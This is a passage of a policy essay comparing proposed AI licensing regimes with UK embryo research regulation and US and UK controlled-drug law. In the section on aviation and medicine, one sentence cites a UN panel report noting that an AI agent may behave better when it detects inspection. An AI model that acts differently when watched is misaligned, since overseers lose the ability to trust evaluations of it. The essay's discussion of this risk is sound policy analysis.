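De Mooy's main criticism of the FLOP thresholds is that they measure the computing used to train a model rather than the danger it poses. A legislature can write the figure into a statute and a company can predict whether it will apply, which is an advantage over the secret American threshold. But better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing, and later training can add abilities without pushing a model over the threshold. She suggests using a public figure only to decide which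 models to examine, and then testing what those models can do. She compares this with export rules on encryption, under which the government has long published the key lengths that trigger controls but kept its assessment methods secret.

### ControlAI's plan

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, has proposed the most complete licensing system. In the American version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, Congress would turn the government's AI testing institute into an independent agency. The president would nominate its commissioners from both parties, and the Senate would confirm them. The agency would issue three kinds of licence:

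- a training licence for developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second
- an application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model

An AI Security Board inside the agency would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application. Experts would staff the board, and it would also hear from industry, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. A separate Scientific Advisory Group, drawn from leading universities, would advise the board but have no real power, so scientists would need seats on the board to take part in its decisions.

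Of the licences in these proposals, only the application licence would require applicants to declare what they will use the model for and in which sectors. But the plan lists no grounds for refusing a declared purpose beyond its general concern with catastrophic risk and national security. The declaration seems meant to stop a company from getting a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then selling it for everything, thereby avoiding each sector's regulators. If the television producer from the hospital example declared "entertainment", the agency would probably check the model and the safeguards without judging whether a game show was a worthwhile use of the model.

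The agency could also ban some capabilities outright. One ban would stop AI from entering outside networks, "even with authorisation", if the agency judged the extent of that access unsafe. This could prohibit the hospital's penetration test even though the hospital had agreed to it and everyone thought it worthwhile. The agency would be acting on technical grounds, but it would be overruling the consent that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes rely on.

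ControlAI's British version has the same three licences under the government's science department, but does not require applicants to declare their purposes. Both versions are still proposals from a campaign group.

| Law or proposal | What needs permission | Who sets the threshold | What scientists decide | Refusal on moral grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | No licence for models; judges approve some police uses | Legislature, with room for the Commission to adjust | Panel can issue alerts; Commission decides | Yes, by the legislature in Article 5 |
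| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023 outline) | Companies developing advanced or high-risk models | Left open | No defined role | Not by the licensing body; Congress would ban some uses |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | Deployment, which depends on taking part in tests | Congress, at 10^26 FLOP | Government testers report on risk | No |
| Great American AI Act (2026 bill), as De Mooy describes it | Nothing; developers have duties | Congress, at 10^26 FLOP | Auditors and testers check systems | No approval of uses |
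| ControlAI, US version | Training, data centres and applications | Board, starting from 10^25 FLOP for training | Advisory group advises; experts on the board decide | Purposes declared, but no moral test |
| ControlAI, UK version | Training, data centres and applications | Board, starting from 10^25 FLOP for training | Advisory group advises | No moral test |

These proposals mostly leave the uses open, since none of them would let a regulator reject a safe use as wrong or worthless. It is doubtful, however, that they license models as a group. The 2023 framework licenses companies, the two later bills rely on testing and audits, and only ControlAI would license each stage from the data centre to the finished product.

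### Aircraft, medicines and reactors as templates

Most plans for licensing AI borrow from older systems for approving dangerous products. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares three American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a medicine through laboratory studies, human trials, review, and monitoring after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required a permit to build a reactor, a licence to run it, and features in the reactor to prevent accidents.

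Mark and Scher would apply these ideas before a developer trains a model, before it releases the weights and before it gives customers access over the internet. They draw on aviation regulation for a way to certify models, and on medical regulation for a way to involve the regulator at every stage of development. They draw on nuclear power for built-in protections, such as keeping a model off outside networks and preventing anyone from taking a copy.

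The three agencies treat purposes very differently, and this matters more for permitted uses than the stages do. The FAA certifies that an aircraft design is safe to fly, regardless of who the passengers are. The nuclear regulator does not consider what a power station's electricity will be used for. Only the FDA approves a product for a stated use. A company that has shown its drug is safe and effective for migraine, for example, cannot market it for depression without further approval, though doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for other uses.

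The FDA's approach therefore seems the most promising for AI, but it is the hardest to copy. A company can run a trial of a migraine drug because it knows what result would count as success. A frontier model has thousands of uses, many of them unforeseen by its developer. A regulator could require evidence for a few important uses, such as finding flaws in medical devices, and leave professionals responsible for the rest. Proof that a model works for a purpose would still not establish that the purpose is good.

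Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law to create such a system, and they warn of challenges under the constitutional protection of speech. They also think ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. A developer can change a model's behaviour in an afternoon, whereas an aircraft design may stay much the same for decades, and somebody would have to decide which changes to a model need a new certificate.

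Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that aviation and medicine offer useful practices for AI agents, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but that these may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may behave better when it detects that it is being inspected.

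### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Since Altman's testimony, critics have objected that licensing would benefit the companies that ask for it. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and security staff over millions of customers, but a new one has to pay before it has any customers. The established companies also know the most about the technology, so officials would rely on them when writing the rules. ControlAI suggests funding its proposed agency with fees from the companies the agency would regulate, as the FDA is funded in part. This could make the agency reluctant to offend them.

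The usual reply is that a high threshold spares small companies. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs many millions of dollars, so a start-up that can afford it can probably afford some testing. Small companies may also want stricter supervision of the large ones whose models they depend on. According to Soares, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence". The complaint suggests that some small firms oppose leaving large developers alone, though it was not a request for licensing.

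The reply works better for training licences than for the rest of ControlAI's plan. A three-person company that builds a tool for hospital administrators on top of Claude would need an application licence, however little computing it used. ControlAI would automatically approve applications that closely resembled existing ones, which would help imitators more than anyone with a new idea. A fixed threshold also covers smaller developers as computing gets cheaper.

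De Mooy proposes a time limit on government reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. She also wants officials to give written reasons and developers to have a right of appeal. These rules would help a start-up more than they would help OpenAI, because a start-up cannot survive long without a product to sell and has no contacts in the White House. Licensing would probably still favour large companies to some extent, as the unpublished lists of 2026 did, but a small company could at least read the statute to find out what it had to do.

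## Embryo research in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, Parliament lists the purposes for which scientists may use human embryos, and a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), applies the list to each project. The list is in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which Parliament heavily amended in 2008. The HFEA also licenses fertility clinics. The main objection to the research is that it destroys human embryos, rather than that someone might use it to attack people, so Parliament had to deal with moral grounds openly from the start.

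### What the Act permits

Under section 3, in the part headed *Activities governed by the Act*, a researcher needs a licence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body. Each research licence covers one project and lasts up to three years. Schedule 2 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires the work to appear to the HFEA "necessary or desirable" for at least one of eight main purposes:

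- learning more about "serious disease or other serious medical conditions"
- developing treatments for them
- finding the causes of other congenital conditions, meaning those present from birth
- "promoting advances in the treatment of infertility"
- finding the causes of miscarriage
- "developing more effective techniques of contraception"
- finding ways to detect genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation
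- "increasing knowledge about the development of embryos"

The HFEA may also license work that produces knowledge likely to be useful later for the first two purposes, and ministers can add purposes by regulation.

The HFEA can license a project with a good purpose only if it is satisfied that the project needs to use human embryos. If mouse embryos would answer a question about miscarriage equally well, the HFEA must refuse the licence.

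The HFEA would have to refuse a cosmetics company that wanted to use human embryos to compare two anti-ageing creams, even if the donors had consented, the laboratory was safe and no animal could be used instead. Parliament listed the purposes that can justify using embryos, and developing cosmetics is not one of them. An embryologist with a serious question will rarely be refused for this reason, since the last purpose on the list covers most basic research on early development.

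The Act also prohibits anyone from keeping or using an embryo, whatever the purpose, after the appearance of the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body will form. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting time in the freezer, even if the embryo has developed slowly and has no streak yet.

### How the Warnock committee chose 14 days

The limit comes from a committee that the government set up in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee. Seven of its 16 members were doctors or biologists, and the others included lawyers, social workers and a theologian. The committee presented its conclusions in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually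 called the Warnock Report.

The committee declined to say when life or personhood begins. It thought the question mixed fact and moral judgement, though it looked purely factual, so it asked directly how people ought to treat an embryo. It also denied that adding up benefits and harms could settle the matter, since people might find a procedure unacceptable whatever its benefits. Most of those who gave evidence wanted some limit, but they disagreed about where to set it.

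Biologists could tell the committee what happens on each day, but development is continuous, and the committee found "no one single identifiable stage" at which research had to stop. The organisations that gave evidence knew the same embryology and proposed different limits:

| Proposed limit | Who proposed it or why |
|---|---|
| Start of implantation in the womb, about day 6 | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
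| End of implantation, about day 12 or 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians and others |
| Day 14 | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, because early neural development begins then |
| A few days before day 22 or 23 | People who cared only about pain, because the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, starts to close then |

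The committee chose the primitive streak, which most authorities dated to about day 15, and set the limit just before it. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, traces the choice to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The streak is the last stage at which an embryo can become identical twins, so the committee regarded it as the start of individual development. An embryologist can say when twinning stops, but whether an embryo deserves more protection after that point is a moral question.

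Three members, including a professor of neurology, opposed all research on embryos. Four others accepted research on spare embryos from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. The remaining nine of the 16 favoured allowing both. But the committee agreed that Parliament should decide whether scientists could create embryos for research, because the issue was too important to leave to a licensing body.

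The Warnock Report described that licensing body as "not exclusively, or even primarily, a medical or scientific body" and recommended a chair from outside both professions. Parliament agreed, and the Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA.

### How Parliament widened the purposes

The 1990 Act originally listed five purposes, all connected with reproduction or congenital disease. None covered growing embryonic stem cells to treat Parkinson's disease, for example. In 2000 an expert group under the government's Chief Medical Officer recommended allowing such work, and ministers used their power to propose new purposes.

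The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001 allowed embryo research to be licensed for three more purposes, which were increasing knowledge about embryo development, increasing knowledge about serious disease, and applying that knowledge in treatments. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the regulations and could not amend them. This was quicker than passing a new Act, and it still gave elected politicians the final decision on a change that scientists wanted.

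In 2005 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reviewed the law and supported Warnock's gradualist view, in which an embryo deserves some protection but less than a child does. The committee called this approach the most "ethically sound and pragmatic solution", according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

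Three years later, Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, which combined and amended the purposes of 1990 and 2001, according to its official notes. The new wording covers serious medical conditions as well as serious diseases, so researchers can now study injuries such as a severed spinal cord. The Act also let the HFEA license research on "human admixed embryos", which combine human and animal material.

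In both 2001 and 2008, party leaders allowed free votes on the most disputed questions, so members could follow their consciences instead of a party line. Voters could find out how their representative had voted, though that does not make the results morally right. Nobody could do the same for the partner lists for Mythos 5.

### The Francis Crick Institute's licence

In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to renew her project's licence for stem-cell research, held since 2005, and to add gene editing of human embryos to it. Her team wanted to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable particular genes and learn what they do in the first days of life.

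The HFEA sends each application to outside scientists for peer review. According to the HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*, they check whether the project meets the Act's requirements, whether it needs human embryos, and whether it needs the number and type requested. Inspectors then visit the laboratory, and a committee of HFEA members decides.

HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016), the minutes and inspection report for Niakan's application, shows that both reviewers had doubts. One could not at first support the research, because the team might not get enough embryos at the earliest stage. The committee decided that this was a question of feasibility and should not affect the licence. That seems slightly odd, because a project that is likely to fail may waste embryos, though Niakan limited the possible waste by planning to start each step only if the results of the last one justified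 it.

A reviewer also proposed turning genes down with a different technique, RNA interference. The committee preferred CRISPR because other studies suggested it was more efficient and precise.

The committee then applied the Act's tests. It found that the team needed human embryos because some of the genes under study are not active in mouse embryos at the same stage. It accepted three of the listed purposes: developing treatments for serious disease, learning about embryo development and improving infertility treatment. For the first purpose, it was enough that the study might help "in the long term". This is a low standard, but the HFEA could license hardly any basic research if it demanded proof of a cure.

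Fertility patients had donated 736 embryos to the team under its existing three-year licence. The team had thawed 367 of them and found 118 good enough to use. The new licence did not allow the team to create embryos.

A research ethics committee, a separate body that examines matters such as the donors' consent, had at first told the team to wait for the HFEA's decision. In January 2016 the HFEA renewed the licence for three years on the condition that no gene editing began until an ethics committee had approved it. The Act also forbade anyone to place an edited embryo in a woman.

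The four committee members included a bishop, Lee Rayfield. Their legal adviser told them they did not have to renew the licence but would need to give reasons for departing from earlier decisions. The minutes record no debate about whether editing a human embryo is wrong in itself. Parliament had largely settled that question, so the committee could concentrate on questions about mice, numbers and paperwork. HFEA's *Genome editing* (2017) notes that laboratories had been able to apply for such licences since October 2009.

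If the HFEA had refused, Niakan could have asked an appeals committee to reconsider and then gone to the High Court on a point of law. People whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns down have neither option under the companies' published rules.

### Old words and new techniques

Opponents of research can also go to court. Two of their cases reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, and both are known as Quintavalle, after the campaigners who brought them.

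The first case concerned cloning. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". In cell nuclear replacement, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with that of an ordinary body cell. The egg can then develop like an embryo, although no sperm has fertilised it. The Pro-Life Alliance argued that such an embryo fell outside the Act, so the HFEA had no power to license it. The argument was awkward for opponents of embryo research, because if it succeeded, scientists could clone embryos for research without a licence until Parliament passed a new law. However, a win would also have forced Parliament to address cloning.

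A High Court judge agreed with the Alliance. The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned his ruling in January 2002 (Hansard, 2002), and the House of Lords upheld that decision in March 2003. *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, a digest of the case, reports Lord Steyn's view that courts should usually treat an Act as "always speaking", meaning that its words can apply to later inventions. Parliament had wanted to regulate all embryos outside the body, and it mentioned fertilisation only because nobody in 1990 knew another way to create them.

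The Alliance also argued that the HFEA could not license the technique even if the 1990 Act applied, because the Act banned replacing the nucleus of a cell "of an embryo". The judges rejected this too, because the nucleus goes into an egg that is not yet an embryo. They read the definition of an embryo broadly and the ban literally. This is defensible, but both readings gave the government the result it wanted.

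In 2008 Parliament amended the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act to cover an egg undergoing fertilisation "or any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". The amended Act also lets ministers extend the definition by regulation as science develops. A statute on AI that named today's training methods would need a similar power.

The second case was about treatment and tested how far the HFEA could make moral choices by itself. Raj and Shahana Hashmi had a son with a serious blood disorder, and they wanted another child whose tissue matched his so that doctors could treat him with blood from the umbilical cord. That meant testing embryos for a tissue match as well as for the disease. The HFEA allowed it, but Comment on Reproductive Ethics, a campaign group led by Josephine Quintavalle, objected that Parliament had never given the HFEA that power. *Reproductive Opportunities and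 Regulatory Challenges* calls the objection "by no means a hopeless cause", because the Act made no clear provision for testing embryos.

The group won in the High Court but lost on appeal, and again in the House of Lords in April 2005. BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of “saviour siblings”* reports that the judges thought the HFEA's discretion was wide enough for it to allow selection even on social grounds, though it was unlikely to license this. On that reading, a clinic could have applied to test embryos for eye colour, and the HFEA could have refused simply because it thought the practice wrong.

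Progress Educational Trust's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* explains that the court expected the HFEA, as a specialist regulator, to make quick, informed decisions using the best medical science. The Trust, a charity that supports fertility patients and embryo research, also asks whether an elected body should make such choices instead. The HFEA could use medical science to determine whether a tissue test was accurate, but not to show that parents may choose one child partly to help another. The HFEA's advantage was speed, which mattered a great deal to a family with a sick child.

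In 2008, Parliament took back much of the HFEA's discretion over embryo testing. It listed the reasons for which clinics may test embryos, including tissue matching for a seriously ill sibling, and banned choosing a child's sex for social reasons. The tissue matching that the HFEA had allowed for the Hashmis therefore remained legal, but the HFEA could no longer permit testing for other reasons, such as choosing eye colour.

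### Pressure to go beyond 14 days

For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two research groups grew them for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, removed growth beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It recommended public discussion first, followed by specialist review of each project where the law allows it. Its guidelines have no legal force in Britain, but the change removed one argument for the rule, that scientists themselves supported it.

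Scientists can also do some of this research on stem-cell-based embryo models instead of embryos. These models are clusters of cells that form without fertilisation and organise themselves much like an early embryo. They probably fall outside the Act for now, but a model that could develop as fully as an embryo might come within it, for much the same reason as cloned embryos did in 2003.

In July 2024 a group convened by the Progress Educational Trust and the University of Cambridge published a voluntary code for this work. The code set up a committee to review projects and ruled out placing an embryo model in the womb of a woman or an animal. Researchers must propose and justify a time limit for each project, because the code does not set a single limit for all models. Funders and journals can insist that scientists follow the code, but ignoring it is not a crime. The code is closer to Anthropic's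 access rules than to the Act, because people in the field wrote it and can revise it without asking Parliament. Ministers could replace it by using their power to extend the definition of an embryo.

In November 2024 the HFEA recommended changing the limit for real embryos so that researchers could apply, case by case, to grow them for up to 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders, some of which begin in the third and fourth weeks. Only Parliament can make the change, and it would also have to remove or rewrite the Act's reference to the primitive streak.

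Both sides claim public support. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, accuses the HFEA of ignoring "overwhelming opposition" in its own consultation. The Progress Educational Trust cites opinion surveys from 2017 and 2022 and a public dialogue in 2023 that found people open to an extension. The surveys are probably the better guide to public opinion, since anyone can organise supporters to answer a consultation. But many respondents had probably never thought about a 20-day embryo before the survey.

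The government has not formally replied to the HFEA's wider proposals for modernising the Act, according to an undated PoliticsHome article. The limit remains 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, began reviewing it in early 2025 and promised a final report for mid-2026. Its *Key Messages*, a briefing for a June 2026 debate, described the review as still under way.

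### Is the limit arbitrary?

A contributor to Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* finds twinning an odd basis for the 14-day rule, because a laboratory embryo will never become even one person. He adds that many people support the limit because they mistakenly think the primitive streak is the start of the nervous system, which develops later.

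People who oppose all embryo research also find the 14-day limit hard to justify. *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* describes the research as "lethal experimentation on human subjects". On that view, a 13-day embryo has the same claim to protection as a 15-day one, and Parliament was wrong to allow research on embryos of any age.

Warnock replied that the committee had not drawn the number "out of a hat". According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), she defended it mainly as a limit that people could follow and check, since "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector can compare the dates in a laboratory's records with the limit in the Act. If the limit were instead when an embryo could first feel anything, the inspector would need an expert's judgment, which the laboratory could dispute by hiring another expert.

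This is a good defence of having a fixed limit, but it works equally well for 28 days. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is also partly arbitrary, and drivers must obey it until someone changes it. Concern about pain alone gives little reason to choose 14 days. The case for that number depends on believing that individuality matters, or on a more general wish to stop early.

Supporters of a 28-day limit point to their own biological marker, the closure of the neural tube. However, the people who told Warnock's committee that only pain mattered wanted research to stop a few days before the tube began to close, if they used that marker, so 28 days is too late by that cautious standard. Supporters of 28 days can answer that a closing tube is still far from a working brain, and that the committee thought the nervous system began to function considerably later.

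The harder objection to extending the 14-day limit is that Parliament would be changing it soon after it first constrained scientists. If Parliament did so every time, the limit would only ever prohibit research that nobody could do. But Warnock's committee weighed the research it could foresee in 1984, and it would also be hard to defend keeping the limit regardless of what scientists might now learn. The HFEA's proposal at least leaves the decision with Parliament, whose members would have to vote publicly for a new limit.

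## Controlled drugs: law officers, health officials and doctors

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 governs drugs that people use both as medicines and for pleasure, such as morphine and ketamine. It splits decisions about them between law officers, health officials and doctors. American drug law has no list of permitted purposes like the one Parliament set for embryo research. The Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, places each drug in one of five schedules and registers the people who handle it. The Secretary of Health and Human Services evaluates the science. Doctors choose which patients get a drug, but since 1971 a federal regulation has allowed them to prescribe controlled drugs only for a "legitimate medical purpose".

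Schedule I, the most restricted, is for drugs such as heroin and LSD that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Doctors cannot prescribe these drugs, but they can prescribe those in Schedules II to V, where the controls get looser as the number rises.

### When health findings bind the Attorney General

Under section 811 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General must ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services for a written evaluation before starting proceedings to control a drug or remove it from the schedules. In practice, the Drug Enforcement Administration acts for the Attorney General, and the Food and Drug Administration does most of the Secretary's scientific work.

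The Secretary's recommendations bind the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters, which include a drug's effects on the body, the risk to public health and how easily users become dependent. If the Secretary recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the Attorney General "shall not control" it. The Department of Justice interpreted the provision the same way in a brief.

Suppose a new sleeping pill is being sold on the street. If the Secretary finds that it causes only mild dependence, the Attorney General cannot declare it as addictive as heroin. But the Attorney General can add police evidence about who sells the pill and how widely, and must be satisfied that all the evidence together justifies control before imposing it. The health department can veto a new control but cannot impose one by itself. The Act defines "control" to include moving a drug from one schedule to another,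 so the Secretary's findings matter there too.

There are several ways round the veto:

- In an emergency, the Attorney General can put an unscheduled drug in Schedule I for two years, and sometimes a third. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances*, the Attorney General must consider the Secretary's comments but need not wait for an evaluation, and nobody can challenge the order in court.
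- If a treaty in force in October 1970 requires the US to control a drug, the Attorney General can choose the schedule without the usual findings or hearing.
- The Attorney General can list an immediate precursor, a chemical that manufacturers turn into a controlled drug, without consulting the Secretary.
- Congress can schedule a drug itself.

Congress permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I through the HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed on 16 July 2025. Fentanyl itself is a powerful painkiller in Schedule II, and illicit chemists had been altering its molecule to make versions that no schedule listed. In 2018 the DEA put the whole family of these substances in Schedule I by emergency order, which Congress repeatedly extended before passing the act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2023), a committee report on an earlier bill, also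 proposed adding the class to the statute.

The Act defines the class by chemical structure, so a chemist can no longer evade the law by moving a few atoms. The definition also covers molecules that nobody has tested. Some may be harmless, and one might even reverse an overdose. The trade-off is reasonable if researchers can still study the class, so the Act also changed the rules for research.

### Permission to study a Schedule I drug

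A scientist who wants to give LSD to volunteers needs a registration from the Attorney General, but health officials judge the science. Under section 823 of the U.S. Code (2018), the Secretary of Health and Human Services determines the applicant's "qualifications and competency" and the "merits of the research protocol" (the detailed study plan). The Secretary consults the Attorney General about preventing theft or diversion. If the Secretary approves the scientist, the Attorney General can refuse registration only on grounds listed in the law, such as a drug conviction or the loss of a state licence.

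Health officials could refuse a study because it had too few volunteers to answer its question. This is a technical ground, because they would be judging the study scientifically worthless. The section does not mention studies that are sound but offensive. A police chief who thought it wrong to give anyone LSD would have no say in whether a study was approved.

Congress has further reduced the Attorney General's role in some research. The U.S. Code requires the Attorney General to register a practitioner for cannabis research if a body such as the National Institutes of Health has reviewed and allowed the protocol and the practitioner has shown adequate safeguards against diversion.

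The HALT Fentanyl Act created a quicker route for other Schedule I research that certain federal departments fund or conduct, or that the FDA has allowed to proceed as a drug trial. Scientists already registered for Schedule I or II research can start 30 days after notifying the Attorney General. The Attorney General has 45 days to register other scientists or begin formal proceedings to refuse them. According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, the Attorney General must also publish any special process for particular substances, and an inspector general had to report to Congress on certain fentanyl research by July 2026.

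These changes mostly remove duplicate checks. They give no one except funding agencies the power to rank research by its social value.

### Oregon's assisted-dying law

The 1971 regulation caused much more trouble because it did not specify who decides whether a medical purpose is legitimate. Oregon's voters approved the Death with Dignity Act in 1994, and it took effect in 1997. It lets a doctor prescribe a lethal dose to a mentally competent adult resident who is likely to die within six months. The patient must make a written request before at least two witnesses, and the doctor may not administer the drug. By the end of 2004, 208 people had ended their lives under the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physician-Assisted Suicide and the Controlled Substances Act* (2006).

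The most reliable drugs for assisted suicide are in Schedule II, so Oregon's doctors needed a federal registration to prescribe them. In 1997 the head of the DEA wrote that assisting suicide was not a legitimate medical purpose. Attorney General Janet Reno overruled him the next year because she thought Congress had not meant to displace the states as the main regulators of medicine. Members of Congress then introduced two bills to ban the practice under the Controlled Substances Act, but neither passed the Senate.

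In November 2001 a new Attorney General, John Ashcroft, reversed Reno's decision with an interpretive rule, a statement of how his department read the law. The rule applied regardless of the patient's condition or whether the state allowed assisted suicide. A doctor who prescribed a lethal dose risked prosecution and the loss of the federal registration needed to prescribe drugs such as morphine to any patient.

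Oregon, a doctor, a pharmacist and several terminally ill patients sued. They won in the district court and the appeals court, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court. According to the government's brief on vLex, the question was "who gets to decide" whether a doctor's conduct meets the federal requirement. The government argued that the Attorney General should decide, applying one national standard.

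### Why the Attorney General lost

On 17 January 2006 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government in *Gonzales v. Oregon*, named after Ashcroft's successor, Alberto Gonzales. Much of the case was about deference, meaning how far judges should accept an agency's reading of the law when they might have read it differently. In its reply brief, the Department of Justice argued that Ashcroft was interpreting his own department's regulation, and that courts should accept his reading unless it was plainly wrong.

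Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, rejected this because the regulation did little more than repeat the statute. Ashcroft was therefore interpreting the statute itself, and could claim deference only if Congress had given him power to make this kind of rule.

Kennedy found that it had not. The Act let the Attorney General make rules about scheduling and registration. Ashcroft's rule did not move any drug to a different schedule. It threatened doctors' registrations, but the Act requires an Attorney General to weigh five factors, including the state licensing board's advice and the doctor's record, before finding a registration against the public interest. Ashcroft had not done this for any doctor. He had declared an entire type of medical practice unlawful, which Kennedy thought went well beyond deciding who may prescribe.

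The majority also reasoned that, because the Act gives medical judgements to the Secretary of Health, it would be strange if the Attorney General could decide alone what counts as medicine. Ashcroft had apparently consulted nobody outside the Justice Department.

The judges could still have adopted his reading if they found it convincing. Kennedy conceded that it was reasonable to think medicine means healing, which would exclude ending a life. But he read the prescription rule in light of the rest of the Act, which deals with addiction, recreational abuse and drug dealing. The Act also expressly preserves state law unless the two conflict. Kennedy thought Congress would not have transferred control of medical standards from 50 states to one federal officer without saying so clearly.

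### The dissents

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, would have upheld the rule. He thought the regulation added to the statute, which requires a prescription but does not specify what it must be for, and that Ashcroft's interpretation of the regulation was therefore entitled to deference. He also thought the interpretation was correct even without deference, because medical authorities from Hippocrates to the American Medical Association had rejected assisted suicide. In his view, the Attorney General's power to protect "public health and safety" when registering doctors covered more than addiction.

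Scalia denied that the question called for medical expertise. He wrote that the legitimacy of assisted suicide rests "not on 'science' or 'medicine,' but on a naked value judgment." He seems right, because knowing which dose will kill a patient does not settle whether anyone should prescribe it. This weakens the majority's point about the Secretary of Health, who would have been no better qualified than Ashcroft to answer the moral question.

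But that doesn't mean the Attorney General should answer it. Oregon's voters had already made a value judgement on the same question and reached the opposite conclusion from Ashcroft's. Kennedy's better argument was that Congress had not given Ashcroft the power to overrule them.

Thomas also wrote a separate dissent, arguing that the decision was inconsistent with *Gonzales v. Raich*. In that case, seven months earlier, the court had let federal officials enforce the Act against medical cannabis users in California, despite that state's law. Thomas had disagreed with that ruling, but he could not see why the Act should override California's law and not Oregon's. The best answer is that Congress itself had put cannabis in Schedule I, which left no medical use for California to protect, but had made no such decision about using Schedule II drugs to help patients die.

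### What the ruling leaves to Congress

*Gonzales v. Oregon* concerned the powers Congress had delegated to the Attorney General. American agencies may generally act only on the factors their statutes give them, and the court found nothing in the Controlled Substances Act that let him ban a medical practice he considered wrong. The court did not hold that moral grounds are improper in drug law, nor did it decide whether assisted suicide is moral or whether Oregon's law was constitutional.

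Congress could have banned these prescriptions itself. The majority accepted that the federal government can set uniform national standards for health and safety. Scalia pointed out that Congress had long used its power over interstate commerce to protect public morality, for instance by banning the shipment of lottery tickets across state lines. Either of the failed bills would have given Ashcroft the authority he lacked.

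Under the ruling, doctors also can't define legitimate use however they like. The Attorney General can still act against a doctor who sells prescriptions to addicts. A state can forbid its doctors to assist a suicide, and Oregon's doctors won because their state had allowed it.

A future Attorney General who tried the same thing would probably do worse, because in 2024 the Supreme Court dropped the general rule that judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Commerce Department could have a similar problem in Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June order to Anthropic.

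### Ministers and their advisers in the United Kingdom

British ministers have more freedom to reject scientific advice about drugs. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into classes A, B and C, which determine the penalties for possessing or supplying them. The Act also created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts. Before ministers add, remove or reclassify a drug, they must consult the council or have its recommendation, but they do not have to follow its advice. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve the change.

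In 2008 Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advised keeping cannabis in Class C. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it to the stricter Class B in January 2009, citing stronger varieties and uncertainty about their effects on mental health. The next month the council recommended moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, and the government rejected that too.

The council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, disagreed publicly. He had already written a journal article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and Smith had rebuked him for it. In October 2009 a research centre published a lecture in which he ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised ministers' use of the evidence. Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith, dismissed him on 30 October. Johnson said Nutt could not be both a government adviser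 and a campaigner against government policy.

Johnson's concern was reasonable, because people might have mistaken Nutt's opinions on policy for the council's findings. But Nutt was an unpaid academic discussing his own field, and ministers could already ignore him. Dismissing him warned other advisers not to repeat unwelcome advice in public. Five more council members resigned within two weeks. Under principles the government published in 2010, advisers' academic freedom is protected and ministers should explain publicly why they reject scientific advice.

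In 2023 ministers had to explain their decision on nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which dentists use to relieve pain and caterers use to whip cream. In March the council had advised against controlling it under the 1971 Act. The council acknowledged that heavy use can damage the nerves, but found the harms not serious enough to justify control and worried about the burden on legitimate users. Another law already banned selling the gas for people to get high on.

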